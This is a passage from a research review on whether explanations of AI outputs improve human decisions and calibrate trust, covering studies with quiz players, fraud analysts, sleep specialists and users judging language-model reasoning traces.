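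Whether people were better than the AI on their own mattered much more. When they were, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People identified 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. With pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

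Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, the people who most need help may be the least able to use an explanation to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Expert and novice quiz players

In an early experiment, *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) compared skilled players with novices at Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question appears word by word, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point to answer. A correct answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so players have to judge when they know enough.

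A computer teammate updated its guesses after every four words of the question. The screen could show any combination of three kinds of help: the teammate's ten best guesses with scores, a passage from its training data that supported the top guess, and highlights on the words in the question that matched the passage. For each question, the researchers randomly chose one of the eight possible combinations, including one with no help. Each player saw many combinations, so differences in skill between players mattered less.

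Feng and Boyd-Graber advertised for experts on an online Quizbowl forum and paid online workers to play as novices. The experts competed against each other, while each novice played alone with the computer. The analysis covered 30 experts, who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices, who answered 600. Seven of the experts played all 160 questions. The experts enjoyed the game and wanted to win, which is rare in experiments on explanations, but they were not professionals doing their jobs.

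Highlights improved the experts' accuracy more than any other single display, while passages helped the novices most. Experts gained even more from highlights and passages together, but novices did not, perhaps because they had too much to read. With help from the computer, novices interrupted about as early as experts did, though they were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber concluded that the novices trusted the computer too much.

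One question asked for an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax. Three experts who saw a passage about Thoreau's refusal correctly answered "Civil Disobedience" before the question was half over. Without the passage, no expert answered correctly until 72% of the way through. On another question, the computer correctly guessed Copernicus, but its passage said that the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the guess and gave other answers, possibly because the word "not" misled them.

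The passage about Thoreau contained facts that answered the question, so it would have helped even a player with no interest in the computer's reasoning. It also revealed the computer's guess. Feng and Boyd-Graber compare each single display with no help at all, so the effects they report combine the benefit of an explanation with the benefit of advice. The experiment is more informative about differences between players, although the experts' competition may account for some of them.

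### Whether averages hide explanations that help

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some situations and do harm in others. The Quizbowl results suggest that the same display can suit one group better than another. Bansal and colleagues found a difference between tasks. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5 points more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The opposite happened with beer reviews. Most people working alone got the book reviews that the AI misjudged right, so its mistakes may have been obvious enough to make people wary. But the researchers thought of this after seeing the results, and some tasks will look like exceptions by chance if enough are compared.

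Haag's data give limited support to the idea that explanations work much better in some studies than in others. Across all 68 results, 50% of the variation was not due to sampling error. Removing five unusual results reduced that share to 15%, while the average effect stayed at about 0.10. Apart from a few exceptions, the benefit was similarly small across studies. This does not show whether explanations help with particular cases or people within a study.

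The best evidence for hidden benefits comes from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who predicted when explanations would help and then tested this. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they would gain from it. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the advice unchecked. In one earlier experiment, people estimated the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the AI's explanation listed the ingredients. Adding up the ingredients was about as hard as judging the whole meal.

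On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. In harder mazes, people given explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than people given only the AI's advice. Easier-to-understand explanations and larger payments for correct answers each reduced over-reliance further.

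These results show that over-reliance is not inevitable, and they plausibly explain many of the earlier failures. However, mazes are an unusually favourable test for explanations, because anyone can trace a route and see whether it reaches the exit. A loan officer looking at a bar chart of an applicant's attributes has no comparable way to check whether the applicant will repay.

Less over-reliance does not guarantee better decisions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that made people think harder before they accepted advice, for example by making them wait for the explanation. People followed less of both the wrong and the correct advice.

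## Whether simplified tasks predict results on the real task

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a simpler task and assume that explanations that work well on it will also work well on the real task. Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption by showing the same two styles of explanation to two groups of people. One group predicted an AI's decisions, and the other made the decisions themselves.

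### Judging the fat in a meal

Both groups saw 24 photographs of plates of food. The question for each plate was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on six plates.

One style of explanation showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had identified. When the AI was wrong, an attentive person could often see why. For example, the AI might list avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets, or mistake churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

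In the prediction experiment, 183 people recruited online saw the true answer and the explanation, then said what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the plates themselves. Eighteen had no help, 19 saw the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation. Everyone who saw explanations got 12 plates with each style of explanation.

| | Similar examples | List of ingredients |
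|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| **Making the decision** | | |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed examples, and 62% of them would have chosen that version to help them judge meals. People who made the decisions themselves trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, but they caught the AI's mistakes significantly more often with examples. A designer who followed their preferences would therefore have picked the style with which people missed more mistakes. The preferences from the prediction task happened to favour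 the better style for catching mistakes, but the accuracy of the predictions did not indicate which style was better.

Explanations helped in the decision experiment. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's recommendations, and 74% when those recommendations came with explanations. But they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI.

### Mental effort as the reason

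Buçinca and colleagues think the ratings reversed because the two tasks require different amounts of attention. People asked to predict the AI's decision from its explanation had to study the explanation. They found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding and preferred the easier style. People making their own decisions could ignore the explanation, and the researchers suspect that many found the lists too much work and simply accepted the AI's recommendation. These people may also have taken a more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

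A third study had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand. The people who predicted the AI's decisions had similar preferences. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made participants think about them more. If so, thinking aloud, a standard way to study how people use software, changes the behaviour researchers want to observe.

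This study only weakly supports the theory. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as eight to three would occur about 23% of the time. The graduate students may also have differed from the online workers in other ways. The students tended to accept wrong recommendations more often with examples, the opposite of the online result. Perhaps they were studying the ingredient lists properly, but with 11 people the difference could also be chance.

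People who made decisions noticed more of the AI's mistakes when they saw examples, which gave them good reason to trust that version less. This may explain the reversal more simply. Buçinca and colleagues reported ratings of mental effort only for the prediction task, so their data cannot distinguish between the two reasons.

### How much the reversal shows

The experiments covered one subject, two styles of explanation and a simulated AI. The two experiments also differed in more than the task. The people predicting the AI's answers knew the true answers, earned $2 instead of $5, and rated their trust after every 12 plates instead of every four. In the decision experiment, the explanations also stated the AI's recommendation. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results, so the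 results are unlikely to be due to chance, but these differences could still have contributed to them.

Only the ratings reversed. Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the styles. The prediction task did not reveal the 15-point difference in how often people caught the AI's mistakes, but it was poor by the standards of Hase and Bansal's procedure, because the explanations stayed on the screen and there was no comparison group without them. Participants would have scored 75% by assuming that the AI was always right, but they actually scored 64%. A better prediction task might have revealed the difference.

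The decision task was also simplified, because online workers judged photographs of meals that nobody was going to eat. The results are good evidence that researchers should not use preferences from one task to choose an explanation for another, but weaker evidence that accuracy on a proxy task is uninformative.

### Fraud analysts

The few studies of professionals doing their own work have rarely included a matching proxy task. They can still show which features of the work affect the results.

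*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) studied three analysts who review payments for an online retailer. A model gives each payment a risk score. The system handles the clearest cases automatically and sends the uncertain ones to the analysts. In the experiment, the analysts judged 1,300 past payments, first from the transaction details alone, then with the model's score, and finally with the score and an explanation. The explanations came from the feature-attribution methods LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation showed the six most important features, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it.

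In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and methods but different payments. They thought the earlier design differed from the analysts' real job in several ways. Half of its payments were fraudulent, so they restored the real rate of 15%. They let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as analysts can at work. They also raised the number of payments to 500 per condition and added two placebo explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the transaction time.

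The most important change was a measure of what mistakes cost the retailer:

regret = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue if every decision were correct

Amarasinghe and colleagues set the cost of approving a fraudulent payment at three times its value. They set the cost of rejecting a legitimate payment at 0.8 times its value, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases were worth three times the payment. A mistake about a $100 payment therefore cost $300 if the payment was fraudulent and $80 if it was legitimate, though both mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount.

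| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per payment, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Seconds per payment, 2024 | Regret, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction details | 62.0% | 60 | 76.6% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 | 82.2% | 51 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 83.2% | 58 | 11.6% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 80.9% | 66 | 10.0% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 81.9% | 67 | 9.7% |
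| With random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant details | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62 | 9.7% |

The clearest change was in the effect of the model's score. It made analysts faster in both experiments, but it lowered their accuracy by 11 points in the first and raised it by about 6 points in the second, where regret did not improve appreciably. Accuracy was a poor measure here, because an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition in the table.

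In the second experiment, none of the three explanation methods significantly improved accuracy or regret compared with the score alone. SHAP slowed analysts down by about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14. The slowdown is fairly convincing because analysts saw the explanations after the other conditions, when practice should have made them faster. Even so, they were sure of their decisions more often when they saw these explanations.

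Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusion as drastically different from the earlier one, which is true for the score but exaggerated for the explanations. In the first experiment, accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher with explanations than with the score alone, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the difference was not significant. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that it was. The second study also changed many things at once, so nobody can say which change mattered most. Both experiments used real analysts and real payments, yet their results differed on whether the model's score made decisions more accurate. Recruiting the right people is evidently not enough if the cases and the way decisions are scored differ from those at work.

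In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for something more specific to their job. They wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and wanted the screen to direct them to the relevant details.

### Matching papers to reviewers

Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on the second fraud study, recall that the analysts had to take time from their regular work to participate. For their next project, on peer review, they and their colleagues began with stand-ins. Academic conferences use software to score how well each potential reviewer's past papers match a new submission, and an organiser then makes the final choice. In one survey, 20% of organisers found these scores of little or no use.

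In *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) used news summaries and articles in place of papers and reviewers. Each of 271 people recruited online read 16 short summaries and, for each summary, chose which of three articles it described. They had up to three minutes per question and saw the software's score for each article. On the 12 hard questions, the articles shared a topic and differed only in small details, and the highest-scoring article was correct only a third of the time.

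People who saw only the scores got 46.6% of the hard questions right. With SHAP, which highlighted the words that had raised or lowered the score, they got 35.2%. With an automatic summary, which highlighted three key sentences in each article, they got 36.7%. The best method highlighted the sentences in each article that were closest in meaning to those in the summary. It raised accuracy to 58.6% and cut the average time from 42 seconds to 33. Most people in every group said the highlights were helpful, including the groups that the highlights had made less accurate.

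SHAP may have done badly because it explained a score that was no better than guessing on these questions. The successful method compared the documents, which is what participants had to do. Chen and Talwalkar acknowledge that it did not explain the model.

It is unclear whether the same method would help conference organisers. The researchers edited the summaries so that each fitted only one article, often by adding a detail that the other two lacked. Highlighting matching sentences is well suited to finding such a detail. Choosing a reviewer requires judging whether someone's expertise covers a paper, and several people may be suitable. Kim and colleagues present their task as a first test for promising methods, and Chen and Talwalkar planned to follow it with more realistic studies of peer review. The poor result for SHAP agrees with the fraud study, but the work is too different for this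 to be evidence that the proxy task predicts what organisers would do.

### Sleep specialists

Explanations helped more in a study of sleep medicine, though its design makes the size of the benefit uncertain. For *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) recruited eight professionals who mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in recordings of brain activity. All had at least four years' experience. Each reviewed about three hours of sleep from each of four patients, with help from an AI that suggested where arousals began.

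For two patients, the specialists had the AI's suggestions from the start. For the other two, they marked each recording by hand and then used the AI to review their work. Only one recording in each pair came with explanations, which included the AI's confidence at each moment and the signals that had most influenced each suggestion.

Kraft and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true arousals that a person marks with the share of the person's marks that are correct. The table uses the annotations from the hospital whose data trained the AI as the right answers.

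| When the AI helped | Explanations | Specialists with AI, F1 | AI alone, F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | No | 0.58 | 0.74 | 18 minutes |
| From the start | Yes | 0.54 | 0.64 | 36 minutes |
| As a later review | No | 0.52 | 0.75 | 38 minutes |
| As a later review | Yes | 0.59 | 0.66 | 66 minutes |

Because the AI performed better on some recordings than others, Kraft and colleagues divided the specialists' score by the AI's score on the same recording. By this measure, explanations improved performance by about 30% when specialists used the AI to review finished work, but made no significant difference when they used it from the start.

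The 30% figure is probably too high. Each condition used a different patient, so the comparison mixes the effect of explanations with differences between recordings. Dividing by the AI's score can make this worse. If the specialists had scored 0.55 in both reviews, the ratio would have been 0.83 with explanations and 0.73 without. That apparent 14% improvement would have come only from the AI scoring lower on the patient reviewed with explanations.

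The result also depended on which annotations counted as correct. On the two recordings that the specialists first marked by hand, the AI's help raised their average F1 score from 0.42 to 0.56 when measured against the hospital's annotations. When measured against a consensus built from the specialists' unaided marks and the hospital's annotations, the average was 0.57 with or without the AI. The AI therefore moved the specialists towards one hospital's way of marking arousals, which is useful for consistency with that hospital but does not show that they became better at finding arousals.

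Doctors often rely on the total number of arousals rather than the exact position of each. Totals were scored on how close they were to the hospital's, with 1 being perfect. A review with explanations raised the average score from 0.72 to 0.82, and a review without them raised it from 0.73 to 0.78. Neither gain was statistically significant with only eight people.

The specialists strongly favoured explanations. They rated their trust in the AI at 8.8 out of 10 with explanations and 7.3 without, and their confidence in their own manual scoring at 8.4. One said that explanations made the work much faster, but this specialist took about twice as long with them during the review. Six of the eight preferred to have the AI from the start, even though their totals were closer to the hospital's when they used it as a later review.

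### What to check before relying on a proxy task

A proxy task may favour the wrong design if it forces people to study an explanation that they could ignore at work, so attention is the first thing to check. A researcher can measure it by hiding the explanation behind a button and recording how often participants open it. Studies with professionals need the same check. The sleep study, for example, required its participants to engage with the explanations, which is partly why the work took so long.

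Expertise affects both how much help people need and whether they can spot a bad explanation. Kraft and colleagues cite a study of doctors reading X-rays in which the less experienced doctors gained most from explanations and the experts gained nothing significant. Before testing explanations on stand-ins, a researcher could give the stand-ins and a few real users the same cases without explanations. This extends the pilot test that Hullman and colleagues recommend. If the stand-ins do much worse or make different mistakes, an explanation that helps them may not help the real users much.

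*Stakes* are harder to reproduce, but participants' pay can reflect the relative costs of mistakes. In a proxy for fraud detection, approving a fraudulent payment should cost participants almost four times as much as rejecting a legitimate one of the same value. Participants should also have the same options as people doing the real job. Fraud analysts escalated 5.9% of payments when they saw only the transaction details and 2.2% when they also saw the model's score. This difference would not have appeared if they could only approve or reject payments.

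The proxy task needs time limits similar to those at work, and the results should include how long people took as well as how accurate they were. Practice also matters, because someone who sees an explanation for the first time may study it closely, while someone who sees explanations fifty times a day may learn to read them quickly or ignore them.

The *mix of errors* is the easiest condition to get wrong, because a mix that suits one purpose can be misleading for another. Prediction tests need equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, but an estimate of how people will perform at work needs the real proportions. In the news-matching study, three-quarters of the questions were hard. The best highlights raised accuracy by 12 points on the hard questions but made no significant difference on the easy ones, so the overall gain was about 9 points. It would have been about 3 if only a quarter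 of the questions had been hard. The errors should also be the kind the real model makes, since it is much easier to notice that an AI has mistaken apples for avocados than that it has slightly misjudged the risk of a payment.

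## Whether trust follows the quality of the explanation

The meal study by Buçinca and colleagues showed that people can trust an AI more with the style of explanation that leads them to miss more of its mistakes. A rise in trust helps people only if the system is trustworthy, but researchers often treat it as a success in itself.

### What the questionnaires ask

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define *satisfaction* with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Their questionnaire has eight statements, which users rate from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Three of them are:

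- "From the explanation, I understand how the software works."
- "This explanation of how the software works has sufficient detail."
- "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust the software."

Some studies measure *felt understanding* separately, with a single statement such as "I understand how the model works".

Hoffman and colleagues also compiled a trust questionnaire, mostly from an older one for drivers learning to use cruise control. *Features of Explainability* (2022) contains a version for an app. Users rate how far they agree that the app's outputs are "very predictable" and that they "can count on it to be correct all the time". Agreeing with "I am wary of the app" lowers the score. Other questionnaires score distrust separately. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used one with six statements about trust and five about distrust, which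 can distinguish a suspicious user from one with no opinion.

A high trust score is not always good. If a loan officer's model is right 80% of the time, the officer should disagree with the statement that it is always correct, so the best-informed user of that model would not get the highest possible trust score.

Hoffman and colleagues tested their satisfaction questionnaire in three ways, first by asking 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each statement was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one of the draft's nine statements, which was about irrelevant details, because many people found it confusing. It was the only statement for which agreement meant a bad explanation, so someone who agrees with everything now gets the highest score.

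Next, they calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. For *k* statements:

alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements / variance of the total score)

They obtained 0.86, which is high. This shows that the statements measure the same thing, but not that they measure satisfaction, let alone understanding.

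Eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of cruise control, phone navigation and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations scored 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance. Eight statements rated up to 5 can total at most 40, so this test must have used a different version of the questionnaire. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements. A harder test would use fluent, detailed explanations that are false, since those are the most likely to mislead people.

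### When trust and reliance come apart

Researchers have used the word "trust" for measures of both trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is behaviour. According to *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, some papers measure trust with one direct question, some with a questionnaire in several parts, and some with how often users agree with the AI. A loan officer might follow a model they distrust because they have no time to check it, or overrule one they trust because of something the applicant said.

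Trust and the quality of the explanation often rise and fall together. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) measured people's stated trust and how often they changed their answers to match the model's. Trust depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed.

Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues found a case in which an explanation changed reliance but not trust (*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, 2026). They asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw a computer system's suitability score. For three applicants, the score matched the judgement of graduate students in occupational psychology. For the other three, the researchers made it 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing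 how five features, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

The charts for the wrong scores were wrong in the same direction. In one, the bars for final grade and English skills were negative, although the CV described an applicant with an above-average grade and fluent English. People who saw charts stayed significantly closer to the wrong scores than people who saw none, although the researchers had hoped that they would notice the conflict between chart and CV and reject the score. The charts made no significant difference when the scores were accurate.

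Trust ratings did not reveal the harm the charts did. The correlation between seeing a chart and trusting the system was −0.01 for the wrong scores and −0.05 for the accurate ones. People's ratings of their own understanding did rise, from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5. Researchers who used only questionnaires would have concluded that the charts helped people understand the system and did no harm.

The analysis that found the effect on reliance was exploratory, so the effect needs to be confirmed by another experiment. The wrong scores were also always much too low, and only about 40% of the participants had experience selecting applicants. People who trusted the system more did rely on it more, giving ratings closer to its scores, but the correlation of about 0.5 is too weak for either measure to replace the other.

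### Warranted trust

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call a model *trustworthy* if it can do what people are counting on it to do. They call this expectation a contract and want researchers to state it, because a person may trust a lending model to predict repayment but not to treat ethnic groups equally. They also hold that people trust a system only when they believe they could lose something by depending on it. Asking people whether they trust an AI with a trivial task therefore does not measure trust.

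Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a person who trusts a model because it has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models both cost money, so they often go together, and this person may usually be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse, the person would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted.

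*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Someone who trusts a good model because they like its interface trusts it appropriately, but for the wrong reason, and will not notice if the model gets worse.

The definition leads to a test in which the researcher measures people's trust, makes the model better or worse, and measures their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. In the hiring experiment, trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 when the scores were accurate and 2.53 when they were wrong, so at least some of the trust was warranted.

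Testing an explanation this way requires four measurements:

effect on warranted trust = (trust in good model − trust in bad model, with explanations) − (the same difference without explanations)

Suppose people rate their trust in the good model at 3.6 and the bad one at 3.0 without explanations, and at 4.2 and 4.0 with them. The explanations have raised average trust by 0.8, but they have also made people worse at telling the models apart, because the difference between the ratings has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

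Studies of trust need to separate three questions: whether an explanation raises trust, whether a more faithful explanation raises it further, and whether people trust a model more when it is right.

### Whether having an explanation raises trust

Explanations seem to raise trust a little on average. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.174 to 0.218. Another passage of the paper gives 0.194. The abstract calls the correlation "moderate" and the results section calls it "weak", which is more accurate because it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

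If every study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, the correlation would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.4. Haag found that adding explanations to advice made a difference of only 0.09 in the quality of decisions. The two reviews cover different studies, but the comparison suggests that explanations may raise trust more than they improve decisions.

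The correlation also varied a lot between studies, and Atf and Lewis estimated that 78% of this variation was due to something other than chance. From their figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.4. They do not report separate results for experiments that add an explanation and surveys that ask how explainable people find a system. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* uses the survey approach, since it treats explainability as users' perception of a system rather than a technical property. In such a survey, people who like a system may rate it highly on everything, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect.

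In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts and heat maps explaining seven models, on subjects from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw the visuals for each model twice, once without text and once with a written explanation by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised average trust in the models' predictions from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5, and how well people felt they understood from 3.61 to 3.96. Only 75 participants passed all the attention checks, but their trust rose by about the same amount. An earlier run with 63 other people and an older language model had a similar result.

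Both conditions included a chart or heat map, so the experiment tested the effect of adding text to an existing explanation. The text could also contain other reasons for trust. According to the text about circuit boards, heat maps like this one had raised the share of defects that inspectors caught from 82% to 93%. Truss and colleagues had told the language model to mention such improvements where it could. No single text accounts for the result, since the gain was still at least 0.23 when any one of the seven subjects was left out.

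Statistically, the rise in people's sense that they understood accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. But people gave both ratings about the same screen, and the researchers did not test what they had understood. Truss and colleagues accept that a logical-sounding text may have created only an illusion of understanding. They recommend that researchers also test comprehension, error detection and reliance.

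Neither paper can show whether trust follows the quality of the explanation. Truss and colleagues did not compare correct texts with misleading ones, or right predictions with wrong ones. In Atf and Lewis's analysis, a study where explanations made people trust a broken model would raise the correlation as much as one where they made people trust a good model.

### Whether a more faithful explanation raises it further

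A more faithful explanation should sometimes lower people's trust in a model. Suppose a lending model relies on applicants' postcodes. A loan officer should be more suspicious of the model after seeing an explanation that reveals this than after seeing one that wrongly lists income as the basis. Jacovi and colleagues make a similar point: an explanation leads people to trust a model's reasoning only if they understand that reasoning and it matches what they consider sensible. A good experiment would therefore show people faithful and unfaithful explanations of both a sound model and a flawed one. More faithful explanations should raise trust in the sound model and lower it in the flawed one.

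Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, started from a finding in social psychology that people agree to a request more readily when it comes with a reason, even an empty one. They tested this with an app that recommended meals to people who wanted to lose weight. Thirty people took part in three groups, one given no explanations, one given real explanations and one given placebo explanations.

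The placebo explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. Eiband and colleagues concluded only that this effect "may" exist, and the experiment can't support a stronger claim. If the groups were equal in size, each had ten people, and an experiment that small would detect a difference of half a standard deviation less than one time in five. Eiband and colleagues also deliberately chose a low-risk use, because the effect in social psychology occurred with small requests. People might examine an explanation of a medical diagnosis more closely.

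In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues varied whether an image classifier's explanations made sense to people. People significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense, regardless of how accurate it was while they used it. They were therefore judging the classifier partly by how plausible its explanations were. If an accurate model works in an unfamiliar way, faithful explanations would reduce people's trust in it, and made-up but plausible ones could restore it.

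Researchers have trouble varying the faithfulness of a language model's explanations because they cannot observe how the model reached its answer. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they use indirect tests instead, and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. An experimenter comparing two rationales may therefore not know which is more faithful.

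One way around this is to use explanations that are clearly unfaithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people saw language-model answers with genuine or unfaithful explanations. When people saw the answers one at a time, they rated both kinds equally trustworthy.

In their own experiment, Palod and colleagues showed some participants the *reasoning trace* of the language model DeepSeek R1, the text it produced before giving its answer. Others saw an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards, independently of R1's reasoning. Participants said the independent argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But they accepted about two-thirds of the answers with either one.

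The trace may itself be unfaithful, and people may have found its raw text hard to read. But the independent argument could have described how R1 reached its answer only by coincidence, and people still found it more helpful than the trace for understanding how R1 got there. Together, the experiments suggest that trust follows plausibility more than faithfulness. They can't show how large the difference is, because none of them compared explanations of known faithfulness for both sound and flawed models.

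### Whether people trust right answers more than wrong ones

Palod and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem. Each of the five conditions had about 25 people. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement, so trusting a wrong answer meant missing a payment.

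The researchers define *false trust* as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Over-reliance divides the same number by the total number of wrong answers instead. The table shows both measures, along with the share of right answers that people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. A larger difference means that people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

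| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Difference, in points | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

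Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing only the answer. But in their own figures, false trust was highest when people saw only the answer. They acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that these people knew too little to judge the answer. One-sided arguments raised over-reliance by about 4 points, but traces barely changed it.

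They also conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw reasoning traces did equally well, and every kind of explanation was better than none. With so few participants, even the largest improvement over showing the answer alone, about 15 points, could be due to chance. The experiment is too small to rank the explanations, and it does not support the claim that the one-sided ones only persuaded people.

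People judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either traces or two-sided arguments, but they made different mistakes. Those who saw traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than those who saw two-sided arguments. Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, it was right half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers, they would judge about 72% of answers correctly with traces and about 66% with two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments would do better if the AI were usually wrong.

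The effect of explanations also varied with what people said they knew. Those who said they could not solve a problem judged the answer correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation, 58.9% with a trace and 56.7% with two-sided arguments. Those who said they knew the solution did best without any explanation, at 80.0%, although this group was small.

### When people find an explanation helpful

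In the same experiment, people's ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They rated one-sided arguments helpful most often, and rated two-sided arguments helpful in 72.4% of cases. The table groups their judgments of the answers by whether they found the explanation helpful.

| Explanation | Answers accepted when helpful | Correct judgements when helpful | Correct judgements when unhelpful |
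|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 86.7% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Summary of the trace | 77.3% | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 69.3% | 59.6% | 50.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 59.7% | 64.0% | 50.9% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly nine in ten answers, although only half of the answers in the experiment were right. They judged the answers less accurately than people who found the trace unhelpful. Among people shown two-sided arguments, those who found the arguments helpful judged more accurately than those who didn't.

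Palod and colleagues interpret this as a sign that convincing traces mislead people. That is plausible, but participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so someone who had just rejected an answer might have called its trace unhelpful for that reason. Participants also weren't assigned to find a trace helpful or unhelpful, so comparing the two ratings means comparing different people and different questions. Designers should still be wary of choosing between traces by asking users which ones helped.

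### Giving people reasons to doubt

The evidence for explanations that argue both sides is mixed, since the ones Bansal and colleagues tested did not significantly improve accuracy. Two-sided arguments seem to make people more critical, but any gain in accuracy depends on people being able to tell which side has the better argument.

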